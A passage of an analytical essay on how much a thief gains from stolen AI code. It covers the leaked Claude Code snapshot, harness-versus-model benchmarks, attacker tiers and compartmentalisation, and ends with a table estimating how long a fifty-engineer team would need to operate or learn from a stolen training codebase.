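Anthropic kept changing Claude Code after the March snapshot. *Harness Engineering: Anatomy, Architecture, and Evolution of Coding Agents* (Barbaste, Darrigol et al., 2026) compared the source code of eleven agents in July. It still had to use the March snapshot for Claude Code, although Anthropic's current version was by then 2.1.206.

Even that version soon needed an update. *Permission Denied* (2026), a study of coding agents, reports that version 2.1.206 of Claude Code couldn't use Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released later. Requests to the model failed before the agent received a usable answer, and Claude Code didn't recognise the model until version 2.1.219. An unmodified copy of the March code would presumably have failed too, and whoever held it would have had to work out the fix themselves.

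The leaked copies could still use other models, and anyone could still build UltraWorkers' *Claw Code* from source. UltraWorkers tells users to supply their own key for a paid model service, because the program doesn't support logging in with a Claude subscription. Nobody seems to have published a systematic comparison of the copies with later versions of Claude Code, so it isn't clear how far the copies fell behind.

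A thief may not need to keep up with new releases to solve programming tasks. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, tested seven models in three agent programs, including Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent, whose core is about 100 lines long. With four of the models on a set of up to 445 tasks, Claude Code's average pass rate was 0.2 percentage points higher than mini-SWE-agent's (90% interval from 0.9 lower to 1.2 higher). Liu and Han also cite a study in which 35 successive releases of one agent program brought no significant gain with the same model.

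The choice of model mattered far more than the choice of agent program. On the 45 hardest tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 36 or 37 in Claude Code, while a small open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, passed 10 or 11. The program did make a difference in some pairings, and one beat another by 14 points with one DeepSeek model. But most of an agent's ability to solve these tasks evidently comes from the model, which wasn't in the leaked files.

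Much of the code in a commercial agent deals with safety, the user interface and extensions, which such tests don't measure. A competitor might want these parts but could also get them legally, since OpenAI and Google publish the source code of their coding agents. The Information's *Developers Find Ways to Use Claude Code Without Anthropic Models* reports that developers who wanted to use Claude Code with cheaper models had found ways to do so with Anthropic's own version.

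Researchers also read the leaked code for ideas. *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (2026) includes the snapshot in its survey of agent designs. Barbaste and colleagues found that by July competitors were imitating Claude Code. OpenAI's Codex, for example, had adopted Claude Code's exact names for the events that users can attach commands to. But users need to know these names, so OpenAI's engineers could have found them without the leak.

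In the same study, lists of features and version numbers went out of date within weeks, while the general structure of the agents changed much less. The age of a copy therefore matters less to somebody who reads it for its structure than to somebody who has to keep it running.

Stolen training code would probably be harder to use than Claude Code was. A programmer can try a change to an agent program on a laptop within minutes, and the model it uses is available over the internet. Testing a change to training code may take many chips and several weeks.

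### Who the thief is

A group that can steal code may not be able to use it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues divide attackers into five levels by how much effort they can put into an operation. The middle level is ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million. Such a group might copy a training codebase, but another $1 million would pay for less than a fifth of DeepSeek's final training run.

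A small group would do better to look for techniques that improve existing models cheaply. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify fine-tuning, prompting and agent programs as areas where a few people could get more out of a public model. The group could also sell the rest of the code to somebody with more chips.

A skilled rival laboratory has the chips, data and engineers to run almost anything it steals, but it has the least reason to, because its engineers already have training code that they understand. If they copied large parts of another company's code, they would risk leaving the kind of evidence that got people at Avant! convicted. They would gain more by reading the stolen code for a few techniques, and perhaps most from a list of failed experiments.

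A state programme can spend far more. At the highest level, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues imagine about 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. An intelligence service that keeps its access to the company can also take a fresh copy every month, so its copy doesn't fall behind as the licensed one does.

These experts are good at espionage, but other people have to use the code. If the state gives it to an established AI company, that company will get about as far as a rival laboratory would. If the state sets up a new institute and fills it with recent graduates, as the Soviet Union did for IBM's software, progress will probably be slower. Secrecy also hinders the work, because the state may let only a few engineers see the files and forbid them to ask outsiders about what they find.

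### Substitutes for the authors

Former employees are the most obvious substitute for the original programmers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added them to RAND's earlier list of ways to steal from an AI company, and their experts thought that even the weakest attackers could exploit former employees. A former employee could tell the thief which half of the code to ignore and review changes as group A did for group B. Sinovel and Avant! both relied on people who had worked for the companies they stole from.

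But one person rarely knows a whole training system, and an AI company can make this even rarer by dividing insights among separate groups of staff, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider central to security. In one of their examples, a researcher who works on data wants to know how a training recipe responds to different mixtures of text. At the third of five security levels, she gets a summary that leaves out the techniques in the recipe. If a rival hired her, she could explain the data preparation code but not much of the training code.

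Strict separation also makes it harder for the company's own engineers to understand the code. Developers at Microsoft learned the reasons for code by asking colleagues, which engineers can't do if they aren't allowed to discuss their work. The company could end up with many people who each understand one part of the program and nobody who understands how the parts fit together. RAND's experts disagreed about whether the strictest measures were worth the loss of productivity and collaboration.

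A thief can also rely on what the whole field knows. Most of the insights that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list as examples are in published papers, including capping the gradient, dividing the data structures used to train a model among chips, and calculating with less precise numbers. AI companies also build on shared open-source tools, as DeepSeek did with vLLM. An engineer who knows these papers and tools will recognise large parts of a stolen codebase as beacons, in Brooks's sense, and can concentrate on the less familiar parts, which are more worth stealing.

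The company's records may be the best substitute for the author. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that insights reside in communications and experimental systems, among other places. A thief who had the change history, the experiment logs and the author's old chats might know nearly as much about the 0.7 cap as she does.

Coding agents make such records more useful because the agents can search years of messages for every mention of the cap. But the records will include abandoned theories and runs that nobody interpreted, and the engineers may have settled the matter in a meeting. The thief also has nobody to correct a wrong conclusion. Still, a team with an average codebase and good records could probably extend its code sooner than a team with an excellent codebase and no records.

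### An estimate for a team of fifty

Suppose fifty competent engineers could steal a training codebase of a million lines. They could try to operate it, read it for ideas and write their own, or write their own without stealing it. We can roughly compare these options using the figures for successors and learning times from earlier sections, plus some guesses.

| Assumption | Value | Where it comes from |
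|---|---|---|
| Work to write the codebase without AI | 5,000 person-months | Goodman and colleagues' typical program, scaled up tenfold |
| Share of that work left for a team with the code | 40% | Goodman and colleagues' figure for integration and testing |
| Speed on stolen code, relative to the team's own code | 0.19, 0.41 or 0.8 | Mockus's ratios for one group of distant successors and one of local successors; 0.8 is a guess |
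| Time to reach that speed | 12 months | Zhou and Mockus's figure for a large project; a steady rise from zero is a guess |
| Time to read the code for ideas | 3 months | Guess |
| Research needed without the stolen ideas | 24 months | Guess |
| How much AI speeds up the programming | Not at all, 3 times or 10 times | The OpenAI team's own estimate was 10; 3 is a guess |

We also have to assume that the team has enough chips and data, that fifty people can divide the work perfectly, and that AI doesn't shorten the learning, reading or research.

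Let *W* be the work in person-months after the speed-up from AI, and *r* the team's relative speed on stolen code. A team that operates the stolen code works on average at half its eventual speed in the first year, so it loses about six months. It needs about 6 + 0.4*W*/(50*r*) months in total. With no AI and *r* = 0.41, this is 6 + 2,000/20.5, or about 104 months. A team that reads the code and writes its own needs 3 + *W*/50 months, and a team that steals nothing needs 24 + *W*/50.

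| AI speed-up | Operate, at 0.19 | Operate, at 0.41 | Operate, at 0.8 | Read, then write afresh | Write without theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 217 months | 104 months | 56 months | 103 months | 124 months |
| 3 times | 76 months | 39 months | 23 months | 36 months | 57 months |
| 10 times | 27 months | 16 months | 11 months | 13 months | 34 months |

A team working at 41% of its normal speed saves almost no time by having the code instead of writing its own from stolen ideas. Only 40% of the work is left, but at that speed it takes about as long as doing all the work at normal speed. The Soviet bloc, which took about as long as IBM, seems to have had a similar experience. That isn't independent support for the estimate, because both the 40% and the judgement about the Soviet bloc come from Goodman.

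The right speed may be higher than 0.41, because Mockus compared successors with the prolific people they replaced, not with the successors' own work on code they had written. But it may also be lower, because his successors worked for a company that employed people who knew the code, and the thief's team has no such colleagues.

AI could also change the team's speed. If agents explained the stolen code well enough to raise it from 0.19 to 0.8, the time in the bottom row would fall from 27 months to 11. Agents rewrote Bun in 11 days, but they had its creator and a million checks to guide them.

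The share of work left matters as much. If the thief's chips and tools are much like the company's, getting the code to work might take only 10% of the original effort instead of 40%. The team, working without AI at a speed of 0.41, would then finish in about 30 months, much sooner than if it wrote its own code. Sinovel was probably in this position, because it already had turbines that could use AMSC's program.

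In every row, reading the stolen code saves 21 months compared with starting without its ideas. When AI makes programming ten times faster, those 21 months are most of the 34 that an honest team would need. Faster programming therefore makes the text of the code less valuable relative to the ideas in it, as long as the research stays slow. If AI also made the research ten times faster, the research would take 2.4 months, less than the three months of reading, unless AI sped up the reading too.

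These times are for a working codebase to which the team can make ordinary changes. Zhou and Mockus found that developers took on steadily more central tasks for at least three years. If this still holds, a thief's team might operate the stolen code within a year or two but need three or more years to extend it well. If the company rewrites a fifth of its lines every year, about half of the copied lines will differ from its current code after three years. Engineers who wrote their own version from the stolen ideas could start extending it sooner if they had read what their agents wrote.
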